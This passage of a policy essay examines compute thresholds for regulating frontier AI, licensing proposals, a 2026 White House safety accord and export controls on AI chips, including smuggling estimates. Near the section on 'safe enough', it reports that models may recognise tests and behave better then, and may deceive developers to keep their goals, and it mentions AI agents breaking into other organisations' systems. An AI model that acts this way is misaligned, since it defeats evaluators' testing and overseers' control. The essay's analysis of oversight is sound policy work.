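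The measured rate is uncertain. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates of roughly two- to sixfold a year as of mid-2025, and Barnett's sources go from three up to 60. Falling prices cannot settle the matter, because they also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies. The spread makes a large difference to how long a fixed line remains useful:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What took 10²⁶ FLOP takes after two years | Time until it takes 10²⁵ |
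|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

There is already some evidence that capable models can be small. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues included DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B in a list of noteworthy frontier models, and neither is among Epoch AI's 33 models above 10²⁵. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters. By the formula above, a model of that size would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's line, more than three times as many as in the 400-billion-parameter example.

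*Distillation* lowers the compute further. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model picks up much of the larger one's skill without repeating its training. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of worked answers, at two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on those answers takes another 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to about a tenth of the EU's threshold. The small model would usually be weaker than the larger one, but it might be good enough at the one task that worries a regulator.

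Developers can also start from a model somebody else trained. They may *fine-tune* it (train it a little more on specialized material), reuse parts of it in a new model, or enlarge it and continue training. If a law counted only the compute used for the new training, almost all of these models would fall below the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is meant to prevent this by counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results.

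Counting the original run means that a developer can cross the threshold with little training of its own. If a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶. The bill's definition suggests that the start-up has trained a frontier model, although it contributed only 2% of the compute. Its duties would be modest, because the heavier ones depend on revenue and spending. The text is less clear about distillation, because it refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", and a small model that learns from a large one's answers is not obviously a modification of it.

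The ozone treaty did not have this difficulty. A chemical's ozone-depletion potential depends mainly on how much chlorine or bromine its molecules contain and how long they survive in the air. Scientists have revised their estimates, but a kilogram of CFC-12 released today does about the same damage as a kilogram released in 1987. Industry could not make CFC-12 more destructive by using it more cleverly. With the drift in the threefold example, each kilogram would have become three times as harmful every year, and a country could have stayed within its limit while doing more and more damage. The 150-kiloton test limit used yield as its proxy, and yield was more like compute because better warhead design weakened the link between yield and military value.

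A regulator can change a compute threshold, but it is hard to know whether to raise or lower it. Some dangers depend on a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen remains dangerous after better models appear, so a threshold meant to catch it should fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train one. Other dangers come from models with new capabilities that nobody has had time to study. A threshold meant to catch only those models should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe as growing four- to fivefold a year.

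After two years of such trends, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ to track a fixed capability in the threefold case, but rise to between 1.6 × 10²⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁷, which is 144 to 225 times higher, to track the largest runs. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is only slightly above its figure for Grok-3, which may mean that growth has since slowed or that companies disclose less, but in either case a single number cannot serve both purposes for long.

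The FRONTIER Act would require the responsible official to review its compute threshold at least every two years and to consider advances in algorithms, but the official could only raise the threshold, not lower it. This would keep small companies exempt as training gets cheaper. However, if a dangerous capability became available at 10²⁵ FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law before the threshold could cover it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend more flexibility, including the option of replacing compute with another measure.

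### Compute after training

These thresholds all count computation that developers do before release, not the extra inference that can improve a finished model's answers. The model may reason at greater length, or produce many answers from which it or another program picks the best. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network was already competent, but the program played much better when it could also search through possible moves during the game.

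The gains require a lot of compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues set out to explain a pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. If going from 50% to 60% on a test takes ten times the compute, going from 60% to 70% takes another tenfold increase. A company that serves millions of people would need this extra compute for every question and may prefer to train a better model.

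Someone with a single very harmful question has less reason to mind the extra computation. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce a token, so a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take roughly 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU's training-compute threshold. The attempts would help only if the person could recognize a correct answer among them, which is easier for a computer break-in than for a new pathogen.

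Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, compared how the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging voluntary code treat inference, and found that none of them attaches a duty to it. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. The second model would fall a factor of ten below the EU's threshold instead of a factor of ten above it.

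California and New York have the same gap, since they also define frontier models by training compute. The laws do cover some of what happens after training. Developers of models above the threshold must report incidents that happen in use, and the FRONTIER Act would make large developers assess risks from models they use only internally. But no law extends its rules to a model below the threshold because of heavy inference.

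Legislators could try to add limits on inference. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and found that commercial providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them. Cloud companies, for example, could check who their customers are and keep records of heavy use. However, none of the 20 was adequate against a government that ran models itself and wanted to hide it, and cloud companies can't monitor people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Inspecting inference also raises privacy concerns, because an inspector may see what people ask rather than just one company's training project.

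A duty on inference would be much less bounded than a duty on training, because regulators would have to watch an enormous number of questions put to models rather than a few dozen large training runs.

Heavy inference also makes the existing thresholds harder to enforce. Epoch AI's method of estimating training compute from test scores fails for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, because part of their score comes from that extra work. Epoch gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 and could say only that their training compute was probably above 10²⁵ FLOP.

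### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She added that thresholds do not account for how much a model's abilities depend on how people use it. She called the existing thresholds shortsighted and preferred ones that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

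The research on scaling gives her some support. What compute predicts well is *loss*, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a standard formula:

loss = E + A / (parameters)^α + B / (training tokens)^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit A, B, α and β to data. But regulators worry about particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software, which are much harder to predict than loss. On a few tests, larger models do worse than smaller ones. A legislator who sets a threshold at 10²⁶ operations has no formula for predicting what a model trained with that much compute can do.

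Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses and would use compute only as a first filter before capability tests. One advantage they see is that compute correlates with cost, so the rules apply to companies that can afford to comply and exempt most academics and small firms. Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to a law that treats the threshold as a measure of danger than to one that uses it to choose which models to examine.

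Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and using unusually heavy inference. They want legislators to keep the threshold and close these loopholes. Careful drafting can close much of the first three, as the FRONTIER Act's counting rule attempts to do. Heavy inference is harder to address because it adds no training compute to count.

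Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are useful for screening models but not enough to govern them. This seems right for current laws. Catching a harmless model does little damage, but missing a dangerous one is serious because its developer may have no obligations to the state and regulators may not learn that the model exists. The EU's separate category for high-impact capabilities partly addresses this, but someone still has to test a small model to know whether it belongs there.

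## Licensing of frontier AI developers

A developer that has filed the reports California requires may release its model even if those reports describe an alarming risk. A licensing law would prohibit release until an authority approved it. Each licence would be an exception to that prohibition, granted case by case, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided which uses of CFCs were essential.

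Licensing differs most from a power to suspend models when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, so a poorly understood model could have gone ahead. Under licensing, the developer has to make the case for its model, and a lack of evidence counts against the developer.

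### Training runs, releases and companies

A government could license a training run, the release of a finished model, or the company that builds it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes how licences for training runs might develop. At first, companies would notify the government before large runs. Later they would also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators write for nuclear power plants. It would cover the model's expected abilities, the plans for testing it and the protections against theft. Eventually each run might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do.

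An inspector could check much of this, including the size of the planned run and the security of the data center. Security probably needs checking. The research organization RAND has defined five security levels, the third of which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached that level. But the inspector could not test the model, because it would not have been trained yet.

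Because a release licence is decided after the model is trained, the regulator could test the model and ask for stronger safeguards or further training before approving it. By then, however, the company may have used the model internally for months, and someone could have stolen its weights. A release licence would therefore protect more against misuse by customers than against loss of control, which could begin inside the company.

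To license a company, an inspector would look at its security, its staff, its records of past incidents and who has the authority to stop a project. Bank supervisors do similar work, and much of the inspection would require no new science. The weakness of licensing companies is that a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

### Proposals in the United States

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models and let it withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety rules. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for legislation under which an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, on condition that they tested models before release, managed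 risks and reported incidents.

Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 was narrower in that it would have required developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, but would not have required the models to pass. It would have prohibited developers who refused to take part from releasing their models. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

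President Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement on his first day in office, then brought back a form of review by executive order on 2 June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the order as a voluntary framework for examining certain frontier models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order calls for developers to give about a month's access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

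Senate leaders then discussed a stronger measure. Under it, the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan adds that a company could have gone to federal court if the government blocked its model. The negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts.

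Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had also blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner.

The proposals have since become stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing law:

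| Measure | What happens before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Developers may give the government about a month's access | Signed, voluntary |
| Senate leaders' draft | The government could block a model it judged unsafe | Talks stalled in September |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models would need approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | The government would evaluate models and could block them | Discussion draft |
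| Revised FRONTIER Act | Similar, but the least prescriptive of the three bills | Rewrite announced in November |

Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's current approach official. If so, companies already treat the "voluntary" review almost as a request for permission. The legal difference would still matter, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary review when it most wants to release a model.

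### The case for regulating companies

A licensing law must specify who has to apply. Most proposals use training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would use characteristics of the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research or on compute. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. US regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because financial products change too quickly to write rules for each one.

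One objection to compute thresholds is that nobody has settled what counts as training. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and a law would have to say whether that work counts. It would also have to say whether to count computation that a developer may repeat when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. A model that keeps learning from its users never finishes training. If a model above the threshold designs a more efficient successor that falls below it, lawmakers would have to decide whether the rules still apply.

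Lawmakers could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to fall just under the threshold. The answers also matter more now because refinement after the main training run, which once took about 1% of total compute, had grown to 10–20% by mid-2025, according to outside estimates.

A rule that applies to companies rather than individual models avoids much of this. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, did better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company-based rule would have covered it because OpenAI made it. Such a rule can also address dangers that do not come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or leaking a secret training method.

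Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, for now, is to help the public and the government find out how large the risks are. They do not say that companies should need a licence, and their scheme would work with either light or strict duties.

Spending is a good guide to where new dangers will appear first, since the companies that spend most usually build the most capable models. But a spending threshold misses smaller companies that reach the same capabilities later, as training gets cheaper. Licensing companies this way is therefore better for monitoring the frontier than for stopping a particular capability from spreading.

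### Chips as a condition

Licensing also needs a penalty for companies that ignore it, and Belfield suggests restricting their access to chips. A government would allow only developers that accepted oversight to accumulate the very large number of advanced chips needed for frontier training. An unlicensed company would then struggle to train a frontier model at all, so the authority would not have to rely only on fines after the event.

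This would also make secret training runs easier to prevent. Large data centers would report how they use their chips, and auditors would check the reports. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a small mathematical problem to chips chosen at random. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the company's secrets and its customers' data stay private. Inspectors could also visit to check the chips for tampering.

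Belfield expects the burden to be small, because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does one or two a year. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if training became far cheaper or more decentralized. Another practical weakness is that a company that already owns enough chips would lose little if the government denied it more, at least until it needed the next generation.

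Controlling access to chips would help an authority find out who is training frontier models and stop those without a license, but it would not help the authority decide who deserves one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on safety commitments at the White House. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority. They also promised outside evaluations and a review by an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced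 no way of enforcing them. Trump, who described the commitments as "morally binding," said that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models and praised the companies for policing themselves.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

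| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to have an independent board committee review its compliance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a reasonable priority after a year in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

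These commitments are easy to check in a limited sense, since anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. Determining what the auditor should conclude is much harder. The standards are internal, and companies have a month longer to adopt them than to hire an auditor. Auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Under the accord, no company needs anyone's approval to train or release a model, so it is not a licence. Nvidia's signature could have made a difference because it sells chips to most of the other signatories, but the announced commitments do not make those sales depend on compliance. The accord, which Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called "a start", may put in place the staff, records and auditors that a later licensing law would need.

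### Who pays the auditor

Several proposals would have private experts check models on the government's behalf. In one version, the government would set safety goals and license *independent verification organizations* to decide whether a company meets them. Companies that volunteer for checks would get a certificate and, in some versions, protection from lawsuits.

In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics objects that the verifiers would depend on fees from the companies they assess. Stout compares them to credit-rating agencies, which banks paid to rate mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Many investments with the highest rating later lost most of their value.

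A government could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on the whole industry. That would not answer Stout's other objection, that verification works only if the rules are precise enough to audit. An accountant compares a company's books with detailed accounting standards, but an AI verifier would have to decide what a vaguer goal, such as preventing catastrophic misuse, requires of a particular model, and decide again whenever the company changed the model.

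Stout would rather concentrate on particular dangerous abilities. Companies could check the identity of customers who want access to the most sensitive abilities and look for suspicious patterns of use. These checks are a sensible way to address misuse through a company's own service, but they do little about open-weight models or a model that causes harm on its developer's own computers.

### The meaning of "safe enough"

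The companies that would need a frontier licence are few and well known, so an authority could easily find them but would struggle to judge their models.

Even a model's abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, within a year. To compare a model with people on such a task, evaluators would have to employ each person for that long. Much important work also has no answer that a program can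 check.

The same trend makes delay a bigger drawback. A 90-day review, as in the early draft of Trump's order, would last most of one doubling period. A one-month review would last about a quarter of one, but would give testers much less time to find problems.

A safety test also has to detect failures that may be very rare. Suppose an inspector gives a model *n* independent tasks and it never does anything dangerous. If its true rate of dangerous behaviour is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a rough upper limit for *p*:

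p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 clean tests, a model's true rate of misbehavior could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that carried out a million similar tasks a day could misbehave about 300 times daily without contradicting the inspector's result.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can pass any number of tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers disagree about which properties would be alarming. Some experiments suggest that a model might deceive its developers to keep them from changing its goals, but it is disputed how far these experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

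Supporters of licensing can reply that governments license medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors by having experts weigh the evidence, without any universal measure of safety. A cancer drug may have side effects that nobody would accept in a headache pill. No formula sets the exact limit, and regulators would never have licensed anything if they had waited for one.

This is a good answer to the claim that licensing needs a precise number. But those experts have better evidence to weigh. Drug regulators see trials that compare patients who took the medicine with similar patients who did not. Aircraft engineers can calculate the forces on a wing and then load a real one beyond anything they expect in flight, and the wing behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Investigators have also studied crashes for about a century.

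Reactors are the closest comparison because severe accidents have been too rare to provide good statistics. Engineers instead estimate how often a core would melt by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies with well-tested physics. AI developers have no comparable theory that predicts a model's behaviour from its weights, and no list of parts whose failures they can count separately.

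An AI authority that demanded evidence as strong as the evidence aviation regulators require would have to refuse almost every advanced model. If it accepted the evidence that developers can now produce, it would base its decisions largely on how thorough their procedures looked. Either policy might be defensible, but a law that only requires models to be "safe" does not specify which one the authority should follow.

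Early reactor regulation suggests a compromise. The first power reactors had almost no operating record, so American regulators relied partly on strong containment buildings and distance from cities to limit the damage if the engineers were wrong. An AI authority could similarly license a new model for a small group of monitored users, with no access to sensitive systems, and widen the licence as evidence accumulated. Inspectors can check these restrictions more easily than they can predict how a model will behave. The approach would not work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

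## Export controls on AI chips

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles CFCs. They are manufactured and shipped as physical goods, so inspectors can count them, and they are harder to copy than a model's weights. An export-control officer can also rely on laboratory measurements of a chip's speed, whereas a licensing authority would have to judge models, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

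The chip industry is also more concentrated than the CFC industry was. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, though Google and Amazon design some of their own. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made over 90% of advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. By comparison, the EPA counted five CFC producers in the United States alone.

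Most of these chips never pass through an American port. The United States can still control them because it claims authority over foreign products whose makers used American technology. American officials therefore decide whether an Nvidia chip may be shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia.

### How many chips a frontier model needs

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. During training it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and other chips, so it does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so over that time:

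FLOP per chip = 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹

chips needed for 10²⁶ FLOP = 10²⁶ / (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000

A developer with 29,000 H100s could reach California's threshold in 100 days. At $25,000 each, a typical price in smuggling cases, the chips would cost about $725 million. Training a model the size of Grok 4 in the same time would take about 145,000 H100s.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its decision depends on the chip's speed, its destination and who will own or use it.

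BIS measures speed as *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800. It handles 16-bit numbers half as fast, so its TPP is the same for both.

The strictest rules apply to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. For the most powerful chips, BIS applies a *presumption of denial*, meaning it will normally refuse a licence. It reviews applications for some weaker chips *case by case*.

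### From October 2022 to November 2026

The rules have changed often, and not always in the same direction:

| Date | What the US government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of fast AI chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits and covered Chinese companies' branches abroad | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world | Tighter on paper |
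| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Lifted the restrictions on the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the H200, a much faster chip | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access and sales to five more countries | Tighter |

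BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out a largely military justification for the early rules. Nvidia responded by designing chips just below the limits. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that companies legally delivered about a million Nvidia chips to China in 2024, mostly these slower models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious version of the export controls on AI chips. It also controlled the weights of some advanced models. Chip companies and American allies objected to its worldwide scope, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before enforcing it.

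In December 2025 the administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for sale there. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The exporter must also show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders, and it may send China no more than half as many chips as it has sold in the United States. If Nvidia had sold 100,000 H200s at home, it could apply to send 50,000 to China, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months.

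Officials have also disagreed about what the existing rules cover. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever that firm is based. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese subsidiaries may have been able to buy Nvidia's newest chips without a licence for 18 months before that, though Trump officials disputed that there was a gap.

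The newest rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies' data centers there are exempt, subject to monthly reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the US government may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes its own.

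The other part deals with renting chips. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could generally still use them over the internet, for example through a data center in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The limit applies worldwide, and data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

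Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, those chips would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and over ten years to reach 10²⁶. The limit is therefore low enough to stop frontier training at any one site. BIS counts data centers that share work over a network as one, but a Chinese developer could rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centers. The developer would struggle to combine those chips into one training run, but could use them to answer customers' questions.

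### How many chips reach China anyway

Smugglers took roughly 466,000 AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many were faster than an H100, and together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated them from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up about 157,000 chips from cases described by prosecutors and journalists. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number would be 125,000 at an 80% detection rate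 and a million at 10%. Epoch AI based its guess partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, so little of the evidence behind it is specific to chips.

For its China-side estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. It drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the total each time. The typical total was equivalent to 700,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 for the export-side estimate.

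This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both estimates drew on some of the same news reports. The dealer method comes from earlier work by CNAS (2025), a think tank whose researchers found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese websites. They described their data as patchy and probably unreliable. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, as in the 25-megawatt cluster described earlier, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million chips. The real number would be lower if many were newer chips, which draw more power.

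Smugglers have a much stronger incentive to trade in AI chips than they did in CFCs. The entire illegal CFC trade was worth at most $60 million in 2006, while American prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware in a single scheme. Chips also pass through server makers, distributors and resellers, any of whom can divert them. Under the Montreal Protocol, the countries at both ends of a shipment had agreed to the limits, but the Chinese government has no duty to help enforce the chip controls, and selling the banned chips inside China is legal.

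Leaks also matter more for chips than for CFCs, because a fairly small leak could supply a frontier developer. If smugglers evade 3% of a limit on CFCs, the ozone layer suffers about 3% of the damage that the limit was supposed to prevent. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power is also about 3% of the world total, but that is as much as xAI, the developer of Grok, had at the time. If one company gathered all of it in one place, it could do more than 20 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. In practice, the smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, some of whom have only a few dozen.

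### The Megaspeed case

The largest smuggling figures rest mostly on allegations. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say most of the servers went to China, but they explicitly trace only $510 million worth there in the indictment. A smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, has led to a plea deal that covers 1,776 chips.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known case in which investigators suspect, but have not confirmed, that chips were diverted to China. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, whereas Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China, they would make up almost a third of the chips in Epoch AI's list of cases. But the gap does not show where the chips are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached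 China.

It is also unclear who controlled Megaspeed. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) summarizes New York Times reporting on the company. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers, Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by the businesswoman Alice Huang to a new one in Singapore. Four days later it became a certified Nvidia partner, although it had no customers or experience and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then signed up as its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia.

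If Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese owner, its suppliers needed licences even for chips that never left Malaysia. If it was a genuine Singaporean company, it could probably rent those chips to Alibaba legally, though the November rule makes claims about past rentals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's customers.

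Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire sees a massive compliance failure at Nvidia whether or not anyone there knew more.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a rule about chips and has increasingly had to write rules about the people and companies acquiring them, whose identities are much easier to disguise. A laboratory can establish a chip's total processing performance (TPP) in an afternoon, but investigators may need years to work out who ultimately owns a company.

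### Checking where a chip is

Many officials and members of Congress want chips to report their own location. In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared several ways to check where chips are: visits by inspectors, mailing chips in, video calls, inventory software and several electronic location methods. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Feldgoise says that only visits and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

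In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Suppose a chip that should be in Singapore replies to a server there in 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 1,200 kilometres in that time, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply in less than 17 milliseconds. A chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

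Ping-based location checks are cheap because they need only software and some servers in suitable places. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling rates, and in-person visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

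Feldgoise also says that ping-based checks have serious limitations. A slow reply may come from a smuggled chip or a bad connection. A smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet, and investigators would then know that something may be wrong but not where to look. Each chip also needs a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could use another computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. The checks would still help BIS decide where to send its few inspectors by giving it a list of chips that had stopped answering.

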